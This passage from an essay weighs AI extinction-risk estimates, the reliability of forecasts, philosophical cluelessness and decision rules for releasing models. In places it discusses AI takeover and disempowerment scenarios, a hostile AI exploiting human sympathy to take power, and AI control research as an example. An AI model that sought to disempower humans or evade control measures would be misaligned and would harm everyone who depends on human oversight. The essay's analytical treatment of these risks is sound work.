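The panel's forecasts are the most useful for weighing risk against benefit, because they include a baseline. The median forecast of the risk is eight percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least 800 million people, so the increase amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths, slightly more than the 58 million lives in the calculation above. This comparison leaves out many other benefits and any deaths beyond the minimum, so the panel's figures do not show whether AI is a net risk or a net benefit.

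The experts seem fairly hopeful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of them expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, though that question covered only one country and a much shorter period.

### What insiders say

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, estimated a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade".

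Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists older estimates by well-known people, from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such lists need care because sources can report different figures for the same person. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), citing a 2023 post, gives LeCun's estimate as less than 1%, a limit a hundred times higher.

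### What "doom" means

People in the field call these estimates *p(doom)*, the probability of doom. Some cover only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

Dario Amodei, for example, gave a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human ...", as quoted by Scher and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio's 20% was for AI turning out "catastrophic". Neither figure is an estimate of extinction, and we cannot compare them directly with Hubinger's estimate.

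The term "disempowerment" is no clearer. *Levels of Doom*, a forum post, notes that some readers take it to imply extinction, while others think a disempowered humanity could live well. The safety leaders were similarly divided. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans as we know them were gone but human preferences still had a major influence.

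A commenter on that survey put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%. The commenter mostly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and have a 25% chance of causing extinction. Together, these figures imply an expected loss of about 17% of humanity and about a 9% chance of extinction. A journalist could report 35%, 17% or 9% as the commenter's p(doom).

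The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance within a decade would mean a 54% chance by 2100, while a 10% chance by 2100 would mean only a 1.4% chance in the next decade. Hubinger may well expect most of the danger to come early, in which case the 54% figure wouldn't apply, but we can't tell from an estimate that covers only one decade.

Estimates also depend on what people assume. The MIRI prediction applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. Someone who saw a 40% chance of that happening this century, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if it did, would have an overall estimate of 38%, provided they saw no danger from lesser systems.

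Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires a definition of catastrophe, and people can give one without a theory of what is good. The Forecasting Research Institute specifies how many people must die and how quickly. Greenblatt counts extinction only if a takeover causes it within 300 years, and excludes cases in which well-informed people choose to die out.

### What a definition does not fix

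Respondents can understand a question and still give unstable answers. Grace and colleagues asked randomly chosen groups slightly different questions. One group gave a median chance of 5% that AI advances of any kind would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Another gave a median chance of 10% that this would happen because people can't control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely.

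The two groups' answers were closer than their medians suggest. In the first group, 47% put the chance at 10% or more, and in the second 51% did. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Reporting 5% and 10% as clearly different findings therefore overstates the difference.

The format of the answer can have a far greater effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a survey the institute published in 2023. People who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When they had to answer in the form "1 in X", and saw the odds of some other events as examples, the estimate was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

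That question concerned extinction from any cause, and experts who regularly work with probabilities may be less easily swayed. But for many people "5%" may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside the companies hear it as they would hear a 10% chance that their plane will crash.

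### Why nobody can check the estimates

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from how often houses have caught fire in the past. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no such *base rate* for one. Forecasters can sometimes do without a base rate, but then we would want evidence that their earlier forecasts of similar events were accurate, and there have been no similar events either.

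Waiting to see whether AI causes a catastrophe won't tell us much about whose estimate of the probability was better. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 22 people debated and forecast the risk. The participants who were worried about AI put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If the catastrophe happens, there might be nobody left to check the forecasts. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to one, because they gave that outcome a 99.88% chance and the worried group gave it 80%.

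Estimates also depend on who chooses to answer. People who attend a summit on existential risk usually already believe the risk is serious, as the report on the safety leaders acknowledges. The survey of researchers had a better sample, but only 15% of those invited took part. One reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had ignored the invitation.

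AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's organizers, gives two good reasons why worried enthusiasts are unlikely to have produced the result. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. But because their answers matched, the estimate may depend little on knowledge of AI.

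Asking AI systems does not solve these problems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the same question that the researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk doubts that the models judged independently, since they have probably learned from published estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. A user who consults several chatbots may therefore believe in a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

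### How the same people did on nearer questions

We can at least check forecasts about AI whose outcomes are now known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions, on AI and other subjects, that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so their records give no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the AI experts' 3%.

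Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems performed at gold-medal level there in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

Some later forecasts were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly right about test scores on tasks related to AI research. Three-quarters of those forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, so people who worry about AI can evidently still predict its progress well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow in 2025 and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

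The panel again underestimated AI progress in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, its experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest software tasks that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR's time horizon. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. By November, METR's 27-hour horizon corresponded to nearly seven hours at 80% reliability on the curve used earlier, although the tasks were newer.

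These errors affect estimates of the risk because forecasters expect faster progress to be more dangerous. The panel's median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, reports that superforecasters' estimate of extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI arrives. By their own reasoning, forecasters who find they have underestimated the speed of progress should therefore raise their overall estimates.

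That is a reason to adjust the figures, but not to trust them. A person can predict AI test scores accurately and still be wrong about whether governments will react in time, or whether a powerful AI would want to harm anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* does not settle how accuracy over a few years relates to views on long-term risks. The institute hopes to learn more when the tournament's questions about 2030 resolve.

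### Disagreement that survives debate

The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration worked together to find out why they disagreed, but neither group moved far towards the other. If they had disagreed because one side hadn't heard the other's arguments, a long discussion should have brought them closer. The tournament had also encouraged people to persuade one another, yet their final estimates of the probability of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even without the most extreme 5% at each end.

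Debate does change the estimates of people who are new to the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard University before and after an event of about an hour, in which Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered objections. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

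Ten people are too few to show that experts become less worried. But the result suggests that a newcomer's estimate may depend on which speaker they heard last, so a survey of the public partly measures which arguments people have heard.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a survey by Field, who found that experts disagree partly because some know much less than others about the main arguments in AI safety. Field also found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Differences in knowledge probably help explain disagreement among AI researchers in general. They don't explain well why the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who heard the arguments at length, still put the risk at about one in 800. Disagreement like theirs more likely comes from whether people see AI as a tool or an agent, and how AI systems behave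 will matter more to that question than how people argue about it.

### Whether to use the numbers

Some well-informed people decline to give a probability, or give one but call it a guess. Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such figures is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the likelihood of losing control "unusually ambiguous". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in one of the surveys. He says that it asked about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that such speculation distracts from more urgent harms.

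*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments speakers on each side have used, includes the strictest version of this view. Some sceptics hold that a valid probability requires past cases and a known mechanism, so assigning any probability to AI doom is a mistake. But by that rule, nobody in 1962 could have said whether a nuclear war between the superpowers was more likely than a year earlier, even though people had good reasons to think it was. Past cases make a probability more reliable, but people can have evidence for one without them.

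AI Impacts argues that guessing is unavoidable, because every policy is a bet on what will happen. A government that lets companies build superintelligence is treating the risk as acceptable, even if no official has written down a figure. The guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. AI Impacts also considers the surveys useful for refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the exact figure hardly matters for that purpose.

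This is a good argument for asking people what they think, but not for putting the median into a formula and trusting the result. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable. The forecasts are better evidence that informed people take the danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

*The Economics of p(doom)* suggests a way to rely less on such estimates. It calls calibrating p(doom) "daunting" and instead examines how high a probability a benevolent planner should tolerate in return for faster growth. People can calculate this limit from their values and the expected benefits, as Bostrom and Jones do, and then judge only whether the true probability is clearly above or below it.

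### What a range allows us to conclude

A range of estimates settles the question if the whole range lies on one side of the limit. Nearly every estimate is below the 97% limit from Bostrom's choice between now and never, so people who accepted that model would not need a better estimate. The calculation about lives saved gives a limit of 0.7%, which lies between the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so the range does not settle the question.

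When estimates vary widely, a decision can depend on which average is used. Among the researchers who estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment without a date, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. If the highest acceptable risk were 10%, using the median would lead to going ahead, while using the mean would lead to stopping.

Someone who thinks the worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% are equally likely to be right should put the probability at about 10%, the ordinary average. If every such catastrophe killed everyone, they could stay below the limit of 0.7% only by giving the worried group less than about a 3% chance of being right. Being confident that AI is safe enough therefore requires a strong reason to reject the high estimates, and the forecasting records don't provide one. People who give high estimates also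 need reasons for them, because anyone who could show that 20% was far too high would be entitled to ignore it.

People who disagree about the risk can still agree on some ways to reduce it. If a precaution cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, it would save about 160 million lives in expectation if the risk is 20%, and about 960,000 if it is 0.12%. If it did much less harm than the loss of 960,000 lives, it would be worth taking on either estimate, provided both groups accepted that it would work.

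## Whether unknown long-run effects rule out any verdict

Even if everyone agreed on an exact definition of good and bad outcomes, a second argument for withholding judgement would still apply. Most effects of a large change lie in the far future, where nobody can foresee them, and together they may be much larger than the foreseeable ones.

The philosopher James Lenman made this argument in 2000 against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* lay out the steps. Many important acts affect which people will exist, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly. Those people's acts affect others in turn, with no obvious end. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total.

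Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates this with a German priest's story about his predecessor, Johann Kühberger. As a boy, Kühberger is supposed to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, Kühberger's good deed made the Nazi state possible, as did every earlier accident that led Kühberger's parents to meet.

### When unknown effects cancel out

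In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves applies the argument to a much smaller act. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay probably changes which child they have. That child's actions will matter far more than the help did.

Greaves rejects some philosophers' hope that such effects fade with time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows from one generation to the next. The actual effects don't cancel out either. Suppose an act has *n* unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. Their total will differ from zero by about 0.8 × √*n* on average, so a million such effects produce an average net gain or loss of about 800 units. We therefore can't be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady made history go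 better.

But the effects do cancel in expectation. For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If each has probability *q* and the dictator would do damage *D*, the two contribute −*qD* + *qD* = 0 to the comparison. That leaves only the foreseeable benefit to compare. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless.

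Lenman would object that having no reason to favour either story doesn't entitle us to give them equal probabilities. Doing so relies on a principle of indifference, which can contradict itself. For a book of unknown colour, the principle seems to give "red" a probability of one half if the options are red and not red, but one tenth if we list ten colours. Greaves grants that the unrestricted principle is false but argues that some narrower version must be true, since we rely on one whenever we give even odds to an unfamiliar coin landing heads. Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes.

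### Why AI is a complex case

Greaves calls our situation *complex cluelessness* when we have some reasons to think one option's unforeseen effects will tend to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or may lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population may strain the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign money for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide that care. These considerations differ in kind, so we cannot pair each with an equally plausible opposite, as we could with the two stories about the dictator.

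AI has effects of both sorts. Chatbots and driverless cars change where people are at a given moment, and so which children they have. We have no reason to expect those children to be better or worse for the world than the ones they replace, so these effects cancel in expectation. But AI could also make research faster, governments more powerful, weapons easier to build and human workers less necessary. Each of these changes could push the next few centuries in a particular direction, and these directions conflict. Greaves counts any large government decision, such as whether to go to war, as a complex case.

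DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes someone trying to work out whether a pause in AI development would make existential catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up and institutions time to prepare. It might also come too early, while AI systems are still too different from the dangerous ones for the research to be much use. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden afterwards, or careful developers might obey while reckless ones carried on. After much thought, this person cannot say whether a pause is more likely to help or to harm, but doesn't find the two equally likely either.

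### Probabilities without a single value

We can represent such a state of mind with *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose AI leads either to a good outcome worth +1 or to a bad one worth −1, and the baseline is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of the good outcome, the expected value is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

If the evidence only narrows *p* to between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected value lies between −0.4 and +0.4, so we can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

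This differs from thinking that the chance is exactly 0.5. In that case the expected value is zero, and any small improvement makes it positive. If the good outcome turns out to be worth 1.1, the expected value rises to +0.05 and AI becomes a net benefit. With the range from 0.3 to 0.7, the same improvement gives an expected value between −0.37 and +0.47, so the sign is still undetermined. DiGiovanni makes the same point about the open letter calling for a pause. A rise from 34,000 to 40,000 signatures would be slight evidence for a pause, but not enough to settle a question this uncertain.

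A wide range of probabilities doesn't always prevent a verdict. If the benefit of the good outcome were more than 2.33 times (0.7/0.3) the harm of the bad one, the expected value would be positive even if the good outcome had a probability of only 0.3. The verdict therefore depends on the relative sizes of the benefit and harm as well as on how uncertain the probabilities are.

Critics object that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single number. DiGiovanni accepts that they are partly arbitrary but considers a range less arbitrary than a single number. That seems fair when both ends are far from 0.5. But if the lower end might be either 0.49 or 0.51, a choice nobody can justify determines whether there is a verdict.

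### Tiny changes in the risk of extinction

Mogensen combines imprecise probabilities with a rule called *maximality*, under which we should prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. One alternative rule judges each option by its lowest expected value. In the example above, that rule would count AI as worse than the baseline, because −0.4 is less than 0. Mogensen thinks such pessimism may be rationally permissible but surely isn't required.

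Mogensen then applies the argument to a seemingly easy choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a treat, such as a day as Batman's sidekick. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500 by providing bed nets. But bed nets also affect population, the environment and the pace of invention, which may slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. We don't know which, and by an impersonal standard, even a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh the life saved. Mogensen concludes that a rational person who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the bed nets.

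AI could change the risk of extinction far more than bed nets could, so being wrong about the direction of that change would matter more. Mogensen also doubts that campaigns to warn people about AI are an exception, because nobody has good evidence that they improve the distant future.

Mogensen concedes that the argument assumes a range of reasonable probabilities wide enough for the expected effect to be either positive or negative, and that the paper supports this assumption mainly by appeal to intuition. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

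### Outcomes nobody has thought of

So far we have assumed that people at least know what the possible outcomes are. DiGiovanni argues that they don't, and calls the problem *unawareness*. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want superintelligence as soon as possible, to protect humanity from pandemics and nuclear war. Learning about that problem could reverse their view, and nobody knows how many equally important considerations remain undiscovered.

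*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) explains why it is hard to group everything we haven't thought of into one category and estimate its value. For example, people campaigning for the welfare of AI systems might realize that public sympathy could help a hostile AI take power. Whether they should now expect the possibilities they still haven't thought of to be worse too depends on whether people are quicker to notice good possibilities or bad ones. People notice what interests them and what their friends discuss, so the possibilities they know about are a biased sample, and they can't tell in which direction it is biased.

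The possibilities we have thought of are also too vague to value precisely. DiGiovanni illustrates this with research on *AI control*, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. Suppose the research changes the chances of four long-term futures as follows.

| Future | Change in its chance, in percentage points | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
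| AIs that have disempowered humanity settle space | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairly benevolent humans settle space | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Fairly malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The two estimates differ only in the value of a future under benevolent humans, and that difference changes the sign. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, the sign changes because the research makes an AI takeover more likely instead of less, which could happen if companies became complacent.

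DiGiovanni says the numbers come "out of thin air" and that this is the point. They show how easily the sign can change. But many people would reject the idea that a future under benevolent humans is worth less than a third of one run by AIs that had seized power, so the numbers don't show that every reasonable range includes both signs. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, believe that even with imprecise probabilities, no reasonable estimate makes work on AI risk nearly worthless.

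All these arguments are much weaker by a person-affecting standard that counts only effects on people now alive, because most of the unforeseeable consequences would fall on people born later. But long-run uncertainty would matter again if AI let people now alive live for another 1,400 years, as Bostrom supposes.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The debate is still open. Tremlett and Aldred (*Announcing*, June 2026) launched an essay competition offering up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a decisive critique of DiGiovanni's case.

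One common objection is that if the argument were sound, nobody could judge any large act. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), argues that we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be bad, so if DiGiovanni's premises together imply otherwise, one of them is probably false. A commenter replied that the survivors might be more peaceful, or that aliens with better values might replace humanity, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell over an equally confident person who thinks the war would be good. Chappell answered that a sceptic can raise the same doubt about any belief, including the belief that suffering is bad.

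*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a forum post, raises a milder version of the objection. It describes a button guaranteed to have catastrophic consequences overall. Anyone can judge that pressing it would be wrong, so there must be a line between cases we understand well enough to judge and cases we don't, but it's unclear where it falls.

These replies count against the claim that unknown effects rule out every verdict. They do not give a verdict on AI, because AI's effects are much more mixed than those of a nuclear war or the button.

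### Giving near-term effects more weight

Chappell also proposes that an act's visible effects are some guide to its invisible ones. Acts that save lives or help people pursue their own goals are more likely to turn out well than badly in the long run. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown similarly argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences.

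This reply could support a net verdict, since it treats near-term effects as evidence about AI's total effect. If AI's benefits so far exceed its harms, that would be some reason to expect the same later. But the evidence has to be strong enough to move the whole range of probabilities that AI is a net benefit above 0.5. Raising a range of 0.3 to 0.7 by 0.1 at each end gives 0.4 to 0.8, which still includes probabilities below 0.5.

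AI also looks like a plausible exception, because the abilities that make it useful now could make it dangerous later. A society that let AI make its decisions might see good effects for years before the bad ones appeared. The commenter who questioned Chappell's view of nuclear war gives the older example of human prosperity, which has brought suffering to enormous numbers of farmed animals, so what is good for people is not necessarily good overall.

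We could instead give near-term effects more weight because they matter more, whether or not they help predict long-run effects. That makes a verdict easier to reach, but only by changing the standard for judging AI. For example, someone who counts only the next 50 years has reached a verdict on AI's effects during that period, which could differ from its net effect over the long run.

### Whether extinction is an exception

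Most distant events lead to further events that nobody can predict. Human extinction is different because it would leave no later generations of humans to affect. We know much more about a future without people than about the politics of the 24th century. If we also assume that humanity's survival would be good on the whole, we can treat extinction as a very large loss without tracing its consequences further.

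Considering only extinction makes a net verdict easier because the question narrows from all of AI's effects to whether AI raises or lowers the chance of extinction. The answer can still be unclear, since AI might also protect people from other dangers. Suppose the risk that AI adds could be anywhere from 0.12% to 20%, the range between the sceptical and worried forecasters who debated each other. If AI would also remove a 1% risk from other dangers, its net effect is somewhere between a fall of 0.88 percentage points and a rise of 19 points. If it would remove only a 0.1% risk, AI makes extinction more likely across the entire range. A better estimate of the other dangers could therefore settle whether AI raises or lowers the risk of extinction, even without a narrower estimate of the risk AI adds.

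Humanity's survival may not be good. Humanity might spread suffering through space, or happy AIs might take its place if it died out. DiGiovanni adds that knowing an event would be bad isn't enough to justify a particular attempt to prevent it, because the attempt may fail, backfire or cause something else as bad. This last difficulty matters less for a net verdict on AI, which depends on how AI changes the risk, not on whether a given campaign or research project would reduce it.

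### Making a best guess

Some philosophers deny that a rational person can have imprecise probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues for this with a pair of bets. Suppose one bet pays $15 if AI turns out well and loses $10 if it turns out badly, and a second pays $15 if AI turns out badly and loses $10 if it turns out well. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if someone's probability that AI turns out well is imprecise, spanning 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to +$7.50, so maximality permits them to turn down the first and then the second. A person with a single probability would always want at least one of the bets.

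Mogensen observes that we can avoid this result by judging the two decisions together, since refusing both is a bad plan even if each refusal is reasonable alone. Elga's argument, if it succeeds, shows that we should have a single probability, but not which one. Two people with the same evidence might settle on probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. The first would then call AI a net harm, with an expected value of −0.1, and the second a net benefit, at +0.1.

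Chappell replies that there may be a correct probability even if nobody can describe a method for finding it. He also distinguishes hard questions from those about which we are clueless. Being clueless about AI, in the philosophers' sense, would mean that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated. That is a bold claim about a technology people have studied so briefly. The difficulty of the question is enough to explain why a careful person might withhold a verdict in 2026, and it leaves room for evidence to change their mind.

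A best guess is more useful for choosing what to do, because people have to act even when the evidence is poor. DiGiovanni points out that we can choose an option without believing that its total consequences are better. We may have other reasons, such as honesty or a duty to the people in front of us. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, another forum post, quotes Magnus Vinding's example of a stranger in torment, whom we would be right to help without knowing whether this made the world better overall. Similarly, a hospital can introduce an AI screening system for its patients' sake without a view on AI's effect over the next thousand years.

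We may be able to rank two actions when we can't tell whether either is better than the baseline. In the example with values of +1 and −1, suppose a precaution raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.05 at every probability in the range. The expected value with the precaution then lies between −0.3 and +0.5, so it could still be negative or positive. But it is always 0.1 higher than without the precaution, so taking it is better under maximality. This works only if we have good reason to think the precaution helps across the whole range, and DiGiovanni doubts that we have such reason for efforts to make AI safer.

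## How to decide without a net verdict

Governments and companies rarely have to decide for or against AI as a whole. A health ministry decides whether to pay for one screening tool, and a company decides whether to release one model this month, and to whom.

In 2025, for example, several developers released new models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). To make that choice, a developer has to compare releasing the model with the safeguards, releasing it without them, and not releasing it, but does not need to know whether AI is good for humanity on balance.

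### The evidence dilemma

Decisions like these are still hard because AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. A report chaired by Bengio calls this an *evidence dilemma*. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeated the point in July 2026, stressing that the evidence may arrive too late to use. Its statement is not independent of the earlier report, which it cites, and Bengio also co-chairs the panel.

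David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British inquiry that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with the motor car. He advised people to favor decisions they can correct later.

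The dilemma is more severe for some decisions than for others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an *open-weight* model, whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. A government can therefore wait longer for evidence about company-hosted models than about open-weight ones.

### What the UN panel lists as unknown

The UN panel's report ends with examples of questions that it cannot yet answer with confidence.

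| Subject | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether time saved on particular tasks adds up to growth across whole economies, and how much AI contributes through new products |
| Jobs | How AI will change employment, and whether new work will be good and widely available |
| Chemical and biological misuse | How large the risk from private attackers really is, and what would allow them to start a pandemic |
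| Environment | The full use of energy, water and minerals, since nobody measures it in a standard way |
| Supply chain | The combined effects of mining, chipmaking, data work and disposal |
| Governance | Whether existing rules and voluntary commitments work |
| People and societies | How millions of individual conversations with AI add up to changes in public knowledge, civic life and social cohesion |

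Ordinary research could fill some of these gaps. Governments could, for instance, require companies to report their energy use in a standard form. Deliberate pandemics are much harder to study, because the most direct evidence would be an attack. The gap on governance makes the evidence dilemma worse, since a government that wants to act early has little evidence about which measures work. The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and reports that their real effects are rarely measured.

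A decision-maker can act without filling every gap in the evidence. A company choosing whether to filter requests about viruses doesn't need a forecast of economic growth, but it does need some rule for acting on what it knows.

### A model ready for release

We can test four such rules on one invented case. A company has finished a model that gives better laboratory advice than its predecessor and can work unsupervised for days. Informed people put the chance that releasing it would lead to human extinction at anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000. The company can publish the weights, offer it to everyone through its own servers, release it to a few vetted customers first, or hold it back for a year.

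### Setting an acceptable level of risk

A government or company can set a numerical limit on the risk of a specific harm over a specific period, and rule out any AI release that exceeds it. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. It regards a yearly chance of one in a million as broadly acceptable.

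Those figures don't transfer easily to extinction. If eight billion people each faced a separate one-in-a-million risk, about 8,000 of them would die. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but it would almost certainly kill nobody and might kill everyone. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, does this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5 shortly before its release. He gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight but doesn't treat them as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

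People can also state how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure for his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he believes is above 10%.

If the limit is 2%, the company in our example may release its model, since every estimate of the risk is lower. If the limit is one in 10,000, only some estimates are below it, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Häggström would require developers to show before release that the risk is small. The company would then have to refute the estimate of one in 1,000 before releasing its model.

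Limiting the risk of each release also does not limit the total risk. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. To keep the total risk of 35 releases below 2%, the risk of each would have to be below about 0.06%. A regulator would therefore need to cap the total risk for the whole series and divide that allowance among competing companies. Some companies instead consider only a model's *marginal risk*, meaning what it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Each release in a long series could add little enough to pass that test, even as the total risk became large.

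Developers currently usually set the limit on acceptable risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, they often do this implicitly through their policies, and there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. The capability thresholds in company safety frameworks are easier to test than a probability of extinction, but choosing a threshold still means deciding how much risk to accept.

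### Reducing risk as far as is reasonable

Under another rule, the company must take every precaution whose benefit is worth its cost. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of this rule for negligence cases in 1947. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. If a precaution only makes the harm less likely, *P* is the reduction in its probability.

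Suppose a filter for dangerous requests would cost the company and its users $50 million. It would cut the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, which saves 50 lives in expectation. Jones's figures imply a value of about $10 million for each death prevented, so the filter is worth $500 million and the company should install it. Even if the filter prevented only a tenth as many deaths, it would break even. The company can work this out without knowing the model's total risk or total benefit. But it needs to put a dollar value on a life, and also on privacy or political freedom if a precaution affected those.

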